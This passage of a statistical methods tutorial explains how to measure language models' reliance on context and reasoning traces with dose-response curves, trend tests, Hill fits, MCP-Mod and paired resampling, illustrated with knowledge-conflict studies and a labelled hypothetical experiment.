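Models adopted the altered value less often the further it was from the original, and adoption fell faster in models that did better on the test overall. Adoption was also lower when a model was more confident in its own answer, by 1 to 4.5 percentage points for a 10-point increase in that answer's probability, depending on the type of question.

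Wu and colleagues describe the distance both as a departure from the model's own answer and as a departure from the correct one. These differ when the model is wrong. When asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a psychiatric drug, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory, while the reference answer was 30 mg. It rejected a value of 12 mg in one document and adopted a value of 45 mg in another. Adoption appears to fall with distance from the reference answer, since 45 mg differs from 30 mg by a factor of 1.5 and 12 mg differs by a factor of 2.5. It appears to rise with distance from the model's own answer, because the factors are then 2.25 for 45 mg and 1.7 for 12 mg.

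The amount of text also affects how models respond to altered values. When the researchers added four related documents to the altered one, GPT-4o adopted wrong answers much less often (38% of the time, down from 58%) but correct ones almost as often (87%, down from 90%). The extra documents may have confirmed what the model remembered. Claude Opus adopted both wrong answers (24%, down from 29%) and correct ones (78%, down from 90%) less often, which looks more like a general loss of attention to the document.

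The models in ClashEval are now old, but in the 2026 tests with a faulty code executor, newer models also adopted fewer large errors than small ones. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tests Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and three other models on 450 questions, but it varies how well known the subject is instead of the size of the error. Its results are therefore more relevant to the effect of confidence than to the effect of error size.

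### Rejection and neglect

Models may read values that differ greatly from what they learned in training and reject them as implausible, so the falling curve doesn't show that models ignore these values. A model ignores a value only if the value has no influence on its answer. If a model answers 20 mg because the document's 300 mg looks wrong, the 300 mg has influenced its answer.

A model that ignored the document would give the same answer whether the document said 24 mg or 300 mg, so its adoption curve would be flat and close to zero. A curve that falls with distance on the same questions is evidence that the document's value has at least some effect on the answer.

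*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reruns ClashEval with several systems built on Llama-3.1-8B, using a score that can be negative. One of them, GenRead, is an example of true neglect because it never reads the retrieved document. It scored −9.1 with original documents and −9.5 with altered ones. AdaCAD, which strengthens the document's influence, scored 78.9 and −67.0.

Some answers that ClashEval counts as non-adoption still show the document's influence. GPT-4o answered from memory that Ivan Rybovalov was born in Kharkiv. The correct answer was Simferopol, which the researchers had changed to "Simpsonsopolis" in the document. Given the altered document, GPT-4o answered Simferopol. It may have recovered the real name from the absurd one or found a clue elsewhere in the document, but it evidently didn't ignore the text. In another case, GPT-4o answered 1975 from memory and 1977 when given a document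 that gave the year as 1987. That shift could be chance, but a score that records only adoption would miss it even if the document caused it.

A model that almost never adopts the document's value, at any distance, is harder to interpret. It could be rejecting every value or not using the document. To distinguish these, the experimenter needs to test the same value where it conflicts with nothing the model learned in training, for example by replacing olanzapine with an invented drug in both the question and the document and leaving everything else unchanged.

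| Condition | If the model neglects the document | If the model reads and rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Olanzapine, document says 300 mg | 20 mg | 20 mg |
| Invented drug, document says 300 mg | A guess or no answer | 300 mg |

If the model answers 300 mg for the invented drug, it can read and use a value in that position under the same instructions. It might still skip the document whenever it recognises the drug. A more specific test keeps olanzapine but adds a credible reason for the unusual dose, such as a trial of a new formulation. If the answer then moves towards 300 mg, but doesn't when the same explanation is given without the figure, the model is using the value.

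An easier check is to ask the model what dose the document gives. *MWE-ECL* (2026) similarly measures whether a model can retrieve a cue from earlier text separately from whether the cue overrides the usual reading of an expression. On a set of 60 cases, four models followed the cue 87–90% of the time, less often than they could retrieve it. A correct answer to the retrieval question shows that the model can find the value, but it may do so only when asked.

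Instructions can help in the same way. In ClashEval, GPT-4 adopted the document's answer more often when told to follow the document strictly than when invited to use its own judgement. The model could therefore read at least some of the values it didn't adopt under the looser prompt.

Experiments that only remove documents can also mislead when the model rejects a document's content. If the model answers 20 mg even when a document gives 300 mg, deleting the document leaves the answer at 20 mg, and the test shows no reliance. The same document might have changed the answer if it had given 24 mg.

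## Fitting and testing the curve

An experimenter who truncates a trace, adds noise to activations or alters a document ends up with responses at several doses. To draw a conclusion, the experimenter has to choose the doses and the response measure, test for a trend, fit a curve and report the uncertainty. It is best to make these choices before seeing the results, because someone who tries enough response measures and curve shapes will probably find a convincing result by chance.

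### Choosing the doses

The most useful doses are those where the response is changing, and finding them usually takes a small pilot experiment. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that causal tracing is highly sensitive to the noise level. The model can still recover the correct answer when the noise is only slightly weaker than in the original experiments. An experimenter who tried only the weaker noise might conclude that damaging the subject's name makes no difference.

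Drug trials offer rules of thumb for the number and range of doses. The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification Opinion of MCP-Mod as an efficient statistical methodology* (2014) sets a minimum of three doses to test for a trend and four to fit the curve's shape, counting the placebo as a dose. It also mentions a recommendation to use four to seven active doses over more than a tenfold range.

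Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, used a similar rule for language models. The paper compared the effect of steering (adding a chosen direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour) in ordinary chat with its effect when the model worked as an agent. The rule required at least five doses spanning at least a fourfold range, with doses on both sides of the midpoint. Only one of 25 pairs of dose sets from Pinto's earlier work met it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the effect on the agent was 7% of the effect in chat at one dose and 111% at another, so the conclusion from a single-dose comparison would have depended heavily on the dose chosen.

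Repeatedly doubling the dose, as in 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%, covers a wide range with few doses. These doses are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis. The teaching page *Dose response relationships* explains that this axis expands the region where the response changes quickly and compresses the high doses, where the response changes little. Zero has no logarithm, so the undamaged condition has to be plotted separately.

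### Choosing the response

A sudden drop in accuracy can come from a smooth change in the model's probabilities. The invented values below are for a two-option question where the model always gives the more probable option.

| Dose | Log probability of the correct answer | Probability of the correct answer | Probability of the wrong answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 82% | 18% | 100% |
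| 1 | −0.4 | 67% | 33% | 100% |
| 2 | −0.6 | 55% | 45% | 100% |
| 3 | −0.8 | 45% | 55% | 0% |
| 4 | −1.0 | 37% | 63% | 0% |

Each dose lowers the log probability of the correct answer by 0.2. Accuracy stays at 100% until the wrong answer overtakes the correct one between doses 2 and 3, then falls to zero. The model's internal computation does not change abruptly at that point, so the apparent threshold comes from using accuracy as the measure.

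Plotting both accuracy and log probability helps show whether a threshold is real. If it appears only in accuracy, it probably comes from the measure, but if it appears in both, it is more likely to be real. Researchers have debated the same issue for abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that these jumps came from measures such as accuracy, while the underlying token probabilities changed smoothly, according to the review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Some jumps, however, also appear in continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models through training and found the same tipping point in accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and a squared-error score. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models that learned addition from different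 random starting points still fell into separate clusters on a continuous measure.

Continuous measures can also give different results. When an answer's log-odds fall by 2, its probability drops from 99% to 95% if the log-odds started at 5, but from 73% to 27% if they started at 1. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that in GPT-2 XL, the effect of patching looked much more concentrated at the last token of the subject when the researchers measured probability than when they measured the difference between two answers' logits.

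Measuring the preference between two answers also leaves out all the others. In *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), Qwen3-4B had to pick a number from 1 to 30. Small changes to its activations shifted its preference between 17 and 23 in the predicted direction in 70 of 72 tests. But the paper points out that this result doesn't show which answer wins. The model could prefer 17 to 23 more strongly and still answer 7.

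Zaman and Srivastava compared yes-or-no and continuous versions of several faithfulness measures, and the continuous versions did better on all four tasks. Continuous measures are probably also better for measuring a model's reliance on its intermediate computation. Accuracy is still the better main response variable for an evaluator who wants to know how often the system will fail.

### Testing for a trend

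A trend test checks whether the response tends to rise or fall with the dose. It is more powerful than comparing each dose separately with zero, because it combines the evidence from all the doses.

Isotonic regression fits the closest curve that never reverses direction. Suppose accuracy at four doses is 80%, 74%, 76% and 60%, with the same number of questions at each. The rise from 74% to 76% breaks the downward trend, so the method replaces both values with their average, 75%. To test for a trend, the experimenter measures how much better the isotonic curve fits than a flat line, then checks how often chance alone would produce an improvement at least that large. Isotonic regression always produces a curve without reversals, so the shape of the fitted curve is not evidence that the true curve has none.

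The Cochran–Armitage test is for right-or-wrong answers. If xᵢ of the nᵢ answers at dose dᵢ are right, N is the total number of answers and p is the overall share that are right, then

z = Σ dᵢ(xᵢ − nᵢp) / √{p(1 − p)[Σ nᵢdᵢ² − (Σ nᵢdᵢ)² / N]}.

With 60, 50 and 40 right answers out of 100 at doses 0, 1 and 2, z is −20 / √50 = −2.8. A value this far from zero would occur by chance in about one in 200 tests.

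The Jonckheere–Terpstra test uses only the order of the responses, so it suits ratings and log probabilities. It compares every response at a lower dose with every response at a higher one and counts the pairs that go in the predicted direction, with ties counting as half. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) used it to compare 170 people in three ordered groups, with each person in only one group. The standard versions of this test and the Cochran–Armitage test assume that responses are independent, which is not true when an experiment asks the same questions at every dose.

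A simple alternative is to calculate a slope for each question across the doses and test whether the average slope differs from zero. This leaves only one number per question, so the repeated doses cause no problem.

A straight-line test often loses little power even when the response is curved. Haulk, Richardson and Soriano (2026), in *Testing for trends in online experiments*, added artificial trends to data from YouTube experiments and compared a straight-line test with one based on isotonic regression. For a strongly curved trend, the straight-line test detected 41% of cases and the isotonic test 45%. For a sudden step, the figures were 85% and 86%. All of these trends went in one direction, and either test could miss a curve that falls and then recovers.

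### The Hill equation

Once there is evidence of a trend, a fitted curve can summarise it. The usual choice in pharmacology is the Hill equation:

E(a) = Emax aⁿ / (aⁿ + a50ⁿ).

Here a is the dose and E(a) is the size of the effect, such as percentage points of accuracy lost. Emax is the plateau that the effect approaches at high doses, and a50 is the dose that produces half of Emax. The exponent n sets the steepness, as the table shows.

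| Dose | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of a50 | 33% of Emax | 20% | 0.4% |
| a50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice a50 | 67% | 80% | 99.6% |

When n is large, the curve is almost a step, which is how a threshold appears in this equation. When n is small, the effect builds up over a wide range of doses.

Many doses in language-model tests have an upper limit. For example, a researcher can't remove more than 100% of a trace. If a50 is 80% and n is 1, removing the whole trace produces only 56% of Emax. Emax is then the effect of an impossible dose, so the fitted effect at 100% is a better figure to report.

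The Hill curve can't reverse direction, so it is the wrong choice for data that do. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, found two kinds of reversal in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. Steering the model towards autonomy made it use tools more on its own initiative at two and three times the basic strength, but above five times it stopped calling tools altogether. With steering towards tool use, the share of scenarios without any tool call rose from 38% to 58% at double strength, then fell to 26% at triple strength. With 50 scenarios per condition, that rise is only about two standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of a chance error in an estimate), so it is weaker evidence of a reversal than the loss of tool calls under strong autonomy steering.

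Fitting an S-shaped curve to dose-response data can give a badly wrong midpoint. In one of Pinto's experiments, the agent's response to steering rose to 0.995 at a dose of 30, then fell to −0.005 at 43 as its output became incoherent. The fitted curve followed the fall instead of the rise and put the midpoint at 37. The midpoint in chat was about 17, so the agent seemed to need a dose 20 units higher. Comparing the doses at which the observed responses first crossed 0.5 instead put the agent 3.6 units lower than chat. Pinto excluded the case and treated neither figure as a valid estimate.

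A straight line is sometimes enough to describe the curve. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a single slope for each steering curve if a line explains at least 90% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.90) and the slope is positive and statistically significant. This is a fairly weak check that the curve is straight. For example, a line fitted to the squares 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 has an R² of 0.92, although the last step is nine times as large as the first.

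### Testing several shapes with MCP-Mod

An experimenter who tries several curves and reports the best one is more likely to find a trend where none exists. MCP-Mod, which Bretz, Pinheiro and Branson introduced for drug trials in 2005, allows for this. The name stands for "multiple comparison procedure" and "modelling". Bornkamp, Pinheiro and Bretz (2009), in *MCPMod*, describe the method, which has four steps:

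1. Before collecting data, list several plausible shapes and guess the parameters that determine each one, such as a50.
2. Turn each shape into a set of weights, called a contrast, that would best detect it.
3. Apply every contrast to the results and compare the largest test statistic with a cutoff that allows for the number of tests and the overlap between them.
4. If the largest statistic passes, fit the shapes that passed, then choose the best or average them.

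When each dose has the same number of independent observations, the weights are the predicted responses minus their average, rescaled so that the squared weights add up to 1. For five equally spaced doses, a straight line gives weights proportional to −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. An early plateau, with predicted responses of 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, gives weights proportional to −4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and a late jump gives weights proportional to −1, −1, −1, −1 and 4.

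As an example, the table covers the four invented models that gained 40 points from their traces. Each number is a contrast applied to one model's five accuracies, and dividing that number by the standard error of a single accuracy would give the test statistic.

| Model's curve | Straight-line contrast | Early-plateau contrast | Late-jump contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 31.6 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
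| Early plateau | 25.6 | 35.6 | 9.2 |
| Late jump | 26.2 | 9.8 | 34.9 |
| Dip | 29.7 | 4.9 | 39.8 |

The first three curves each score highest on the contrast for their own shape. The dip scores highest on the late-jump contrast, because none of the contrasts allows for an initial fall and the dip's accuracy is far higher at the last dose than at any other. A significant contrast is therefore evidence that the dose matters, but not that the curve has the shape the contrast tests for. The experimenter has to compare the fitted curve with the data, and should include a shape that changes direction if one is plausible. The *MCPMod* software offers a quadratic curve for this purpose.

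The original method assumes a separate group of patients for each dose. Pinheiro, Bornkamp and colleagues extended it to right-or-wrong outcomes and repeated measurements in *Model-based dose finding under model uncertainty using general parametric models* (2013). Their version needs only the estimated response at each dose and a covariance matrix, which describes how the errors in those estimates vary together. They warn against revising the guessed shapes after seeing the data, because this seriously inflates the false positive rate.

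The extended method can still fail when there are few questions. *Randomization-based Inference for MCP-Mod* (2024) points out that the usual estimates may not exist for right-or-wrong outcomes when the dose perfectly separates successes from failures. This could easily happen in a small test where the model gets every question right with its trace and every question wrong without it. The paper instead proposes tests based on the random assignment of doses.

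### When every dose has the same questions

With 200 questions and accuracy near 50%, each accuracy estimate has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. Its 95% confidence interval extends about 7 points either way. A curve through such estimates can show bumps of several points from sampling error alone.

Asking the same questions at every dose usually makes differences between doses more precise, provided the analysis keeps the pairs together. Suppose accuracy is 50% at one dose and 45% at the next. If the two sets of questions were different, the standard error of the difference would be 5.0 points, so the fall could easily be chance. Now suppose the questions are the same, and 14 answers change from right to wrong while 4 change from wrong to right. The standard error is then

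√(14 + 4 − (14 − 4)² / 200) / 200 = 0.021,

or 2.1 points. McNemar's test, which uses only the 18 answers that changed, gives a p-value of 0.03.

Treating repeated measurements as independent can make the uncertainty either too large or too small. Haulk and colleagues showed this with 1,000 YouTube experiments in which both groups of users received the same treatment, so the true effect was zero. Ordinary regression overestimated the standard error of the trend by 43% in one analysis and underestimated it by 21% in another. In the first analysis, joint 95% confidence regions for the initial effect and the trend contained the true values only 55% of the time. Coverage rose to 95% when they recalculated the trend with one subset of users left out at a time and estimated the uncertainty from those results.

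The equivalent for language models is resampling by question. The experimenter draws 200 questions at random with replacement, keeps each question's results at every dose, and recalculates the whole curve. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the values at each dose gives a confidence interval. The same procedure gives confidence intervals for the slope and a50.

Repeated runs on the same questions are not a substitute for more questions, because results can be perfectly repeatable on one set of questions and still differ on another. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models with seven prompt tones, ten times each. It used repeated-measures analysis of variance and the Friedman test, which suit repeated measurements but do not account for any order among the conditions. One model gave identical results in all ten runs,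 so there was no variation between runs to analyze.

Mixed models are another option. They estimate the typical effect of the dose and how much questions vary around it:

log-odds that question i is right at dose d = α + uᵢ + (β + vᵢ)d.

The term uᵢ allows some questions to be easier than others, and vᵢ allows some to be more sensitive to the dose. The analysis may also need to account for other dependence between results. For example, *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) uses a logistic regression that allows for correlation between results from the same random seed, the starting point for training a model.

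The number of questions needed depends on how many answers change in either direction between two doses. If 20% change and the net fall is 5 percentage points, an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level requires about 620 questions. If only 9% change and the net fall is the same, about 275 are enough. Estimating the shape of the curve takes more questions. The European Medicines Agency notes that sample sizes for detecting a dose-response relationship are usually unsuitable for estimating it.

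### Average and individual curves

An average curve can rise steadily even if most individual curves don't. In *Repetition Without Exclusivity*, Cacioli (2026) trained 45 small language models on speech addressed to children. The models read sentences that mentioned two objects and then named one of them zero, one, two or three more times. The response was how much more likely the model was to predict that noun than the other one. For each of nine combinations of model size and training length, Cacioli tested five pairs of nouns on five models with different random seeds, giving 25 curves per combination.

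All nine average slopes were positive. The smallest models with the least training had the lowest slope, 0.58 nats per repetition, and all 25 of their curves rose at every step. The largest models with the most training had a slope of 1.07, but only 12 of their 25 curves rose at every step. Reporting only the slopes would make the larger models' responses look more reliable than the smaller models'.

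Requiring a rise at every step is a strict standard, because a curve has to rise three times in a row. If each step had an independent 80% chance of going up, only 51% of curves would pass. Most of the reversals came after the first repetition. Cacioli suggests that the better-trained models had learned that adults change the subject, so each further repetition made the noun only slightly more likely. However, some of the 25 curves use the same pair of nouns, so one unusual pair could account for up to five of the reversals.

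A less strict standard is rank correlation, which measures how closely the order of the responses matches the order of the doses. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) uses ten doses and counts a curve as rising if the correlation is at least 0.95. A curve can pass even if the responses are swapped in four pairs of neighbouring doses. Readers can see whether the average slope is typical if the share of curves that meet such a standard is reported next to it.

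When the response is either right or wrong, one answer per dose is often too little to draw an individual curve. A model with a 50% chance of answering correctly at every dose will switch between right and wrong answers at random. The experimenter needs several sampled answers per dose, or a continuous response such as log probability.

### A complete analysis

In this hypothetical experiment, a model answers 200 mathematics questions, and each trace contains 20 numbers. In the real arm, the experimenter replaces some of the numbers with wrong ones. In the control arm, they write the same numbers in words, so "84" becomes "eighty-four". Both arms edit the same places, but only the real arm changes the values. The model then immediately gives its most probable answer.

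The doses are 0%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80% of the numbers, and the smallest nonzero dose changes one number. Each dose includes all the changes from the previous dose. Accuracy is the main response measure, and the log probability of the correct answer is secondary. The experimenter makes all these choices in advance.

| Numbers altered | Right in real arm | Right in control arm | Right only in control arm | Right only in real arm | Accuracy lost to wrong values, in points (95% interval) |
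|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 180 | 180 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 174 | 180 | 10 | 4 | 3.0 (−0.6 to 6.6) |
| 10% | 159 | 178 | 24 | 5 | 9.5 (4.4 to 14.6) |
| 20% | 127 | 179 | 57 | 5 | 26.0 (19.2 to 32.8) |
| 40% | 98 | 176 | 83 | 5 | 39.0 (31.6 to 46.4) |
| 80% | 77 | 172 | 101 | 6 | 47.5 (39.8 to 55.2) |

The last column gives the content effect as a loss, which is control accuracy minus real accuracy. Its intervals use the paired formula. At 80%, for example, the standard error is √(101 + 6 − 95² / 200) / 200, or 3.9 points.

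For the trend test, the experimenter gives the six doses weights of −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5. At each dose, a question counts as 1 if the model is right only in the control arm, −1 if it is right only in the real arm and 0 otherwise. Each question's score is the sum of these values multiplied by their weights. The average score is 3.62 and the standard deviation is 4.2, so the standard error is 4.2 / √200 = 0.30. The average is about 12 standard errors above zero, so chance is not a reasonable explanation for the trend.

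The losses rise at every dose and level off, so a Hill curve is reasonable. Ordinary least squares gives an Emax of 50 points, a midpoint (a50) of 20% and a steepness (n) of 2.0. The fitted losses at the five active doses are 2.9, 10, 25, 40 and 47 points, all within about one point of the data. A straight line fits much worse, missing by 9 to 10 points at doses of 20% and 40%. If resampling the questions gave 95% intervals of 42 to 60 points for Emax, 15% to 26% for a50 and 1.4 to 2.9 for n, the midpoint would be fairly well estimated but the steepness would still be uncertain.

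The accuracy interval at the 5% dose includes zero, so accuracy alone can't show whether one wrong number matters. But suppose that at this dose the log probability of the correct answer falls by 0.15 nats more in the real arm than in the control arm, with an interval of 0.08 to 0.22. One wrong number would then have a small effect, usually too weak to change the answer, and there would be no sign of a threshold between zero and 10%.

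Rewriting the numbers in words may also lower accuracy slightly. Between doses of 0% and 80%, accuracy in the control arm falls by 4.0 points, with 13 answers changing from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right. The interval runs from −0.1 to 8.1 points, so there may be no effect. Without the control arm, the experimenter would have attributed the full 51.5-point fall in the real arm to the wrong values.

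The smooth average curve in the real arm comes mostly from questions that fail abruptly at different doses. Of the 180 questions that the model answers correctly with the original trace, 68 stay right at every dose, 96 become wrong at some dose and stay wrong at higher doses, and 16 switch back and forth. Of those 96 questions, 8 first fail at 5%, 13 at 10%, 29 at 20%, 25 at 40% and 21 at 80%.

The experimenter can conclude that the model relies on the values in its traces for many of these questions. Making 80% of the numbers wrong lowers accuracy by 47.5 points beyond the effect of rewriting them, and making a fifth wrong produces about half of the fitted maximum loss. The model may not depend on those values for the 68 questions it still answers correctly, and testing those questions without a trace would help to find out.
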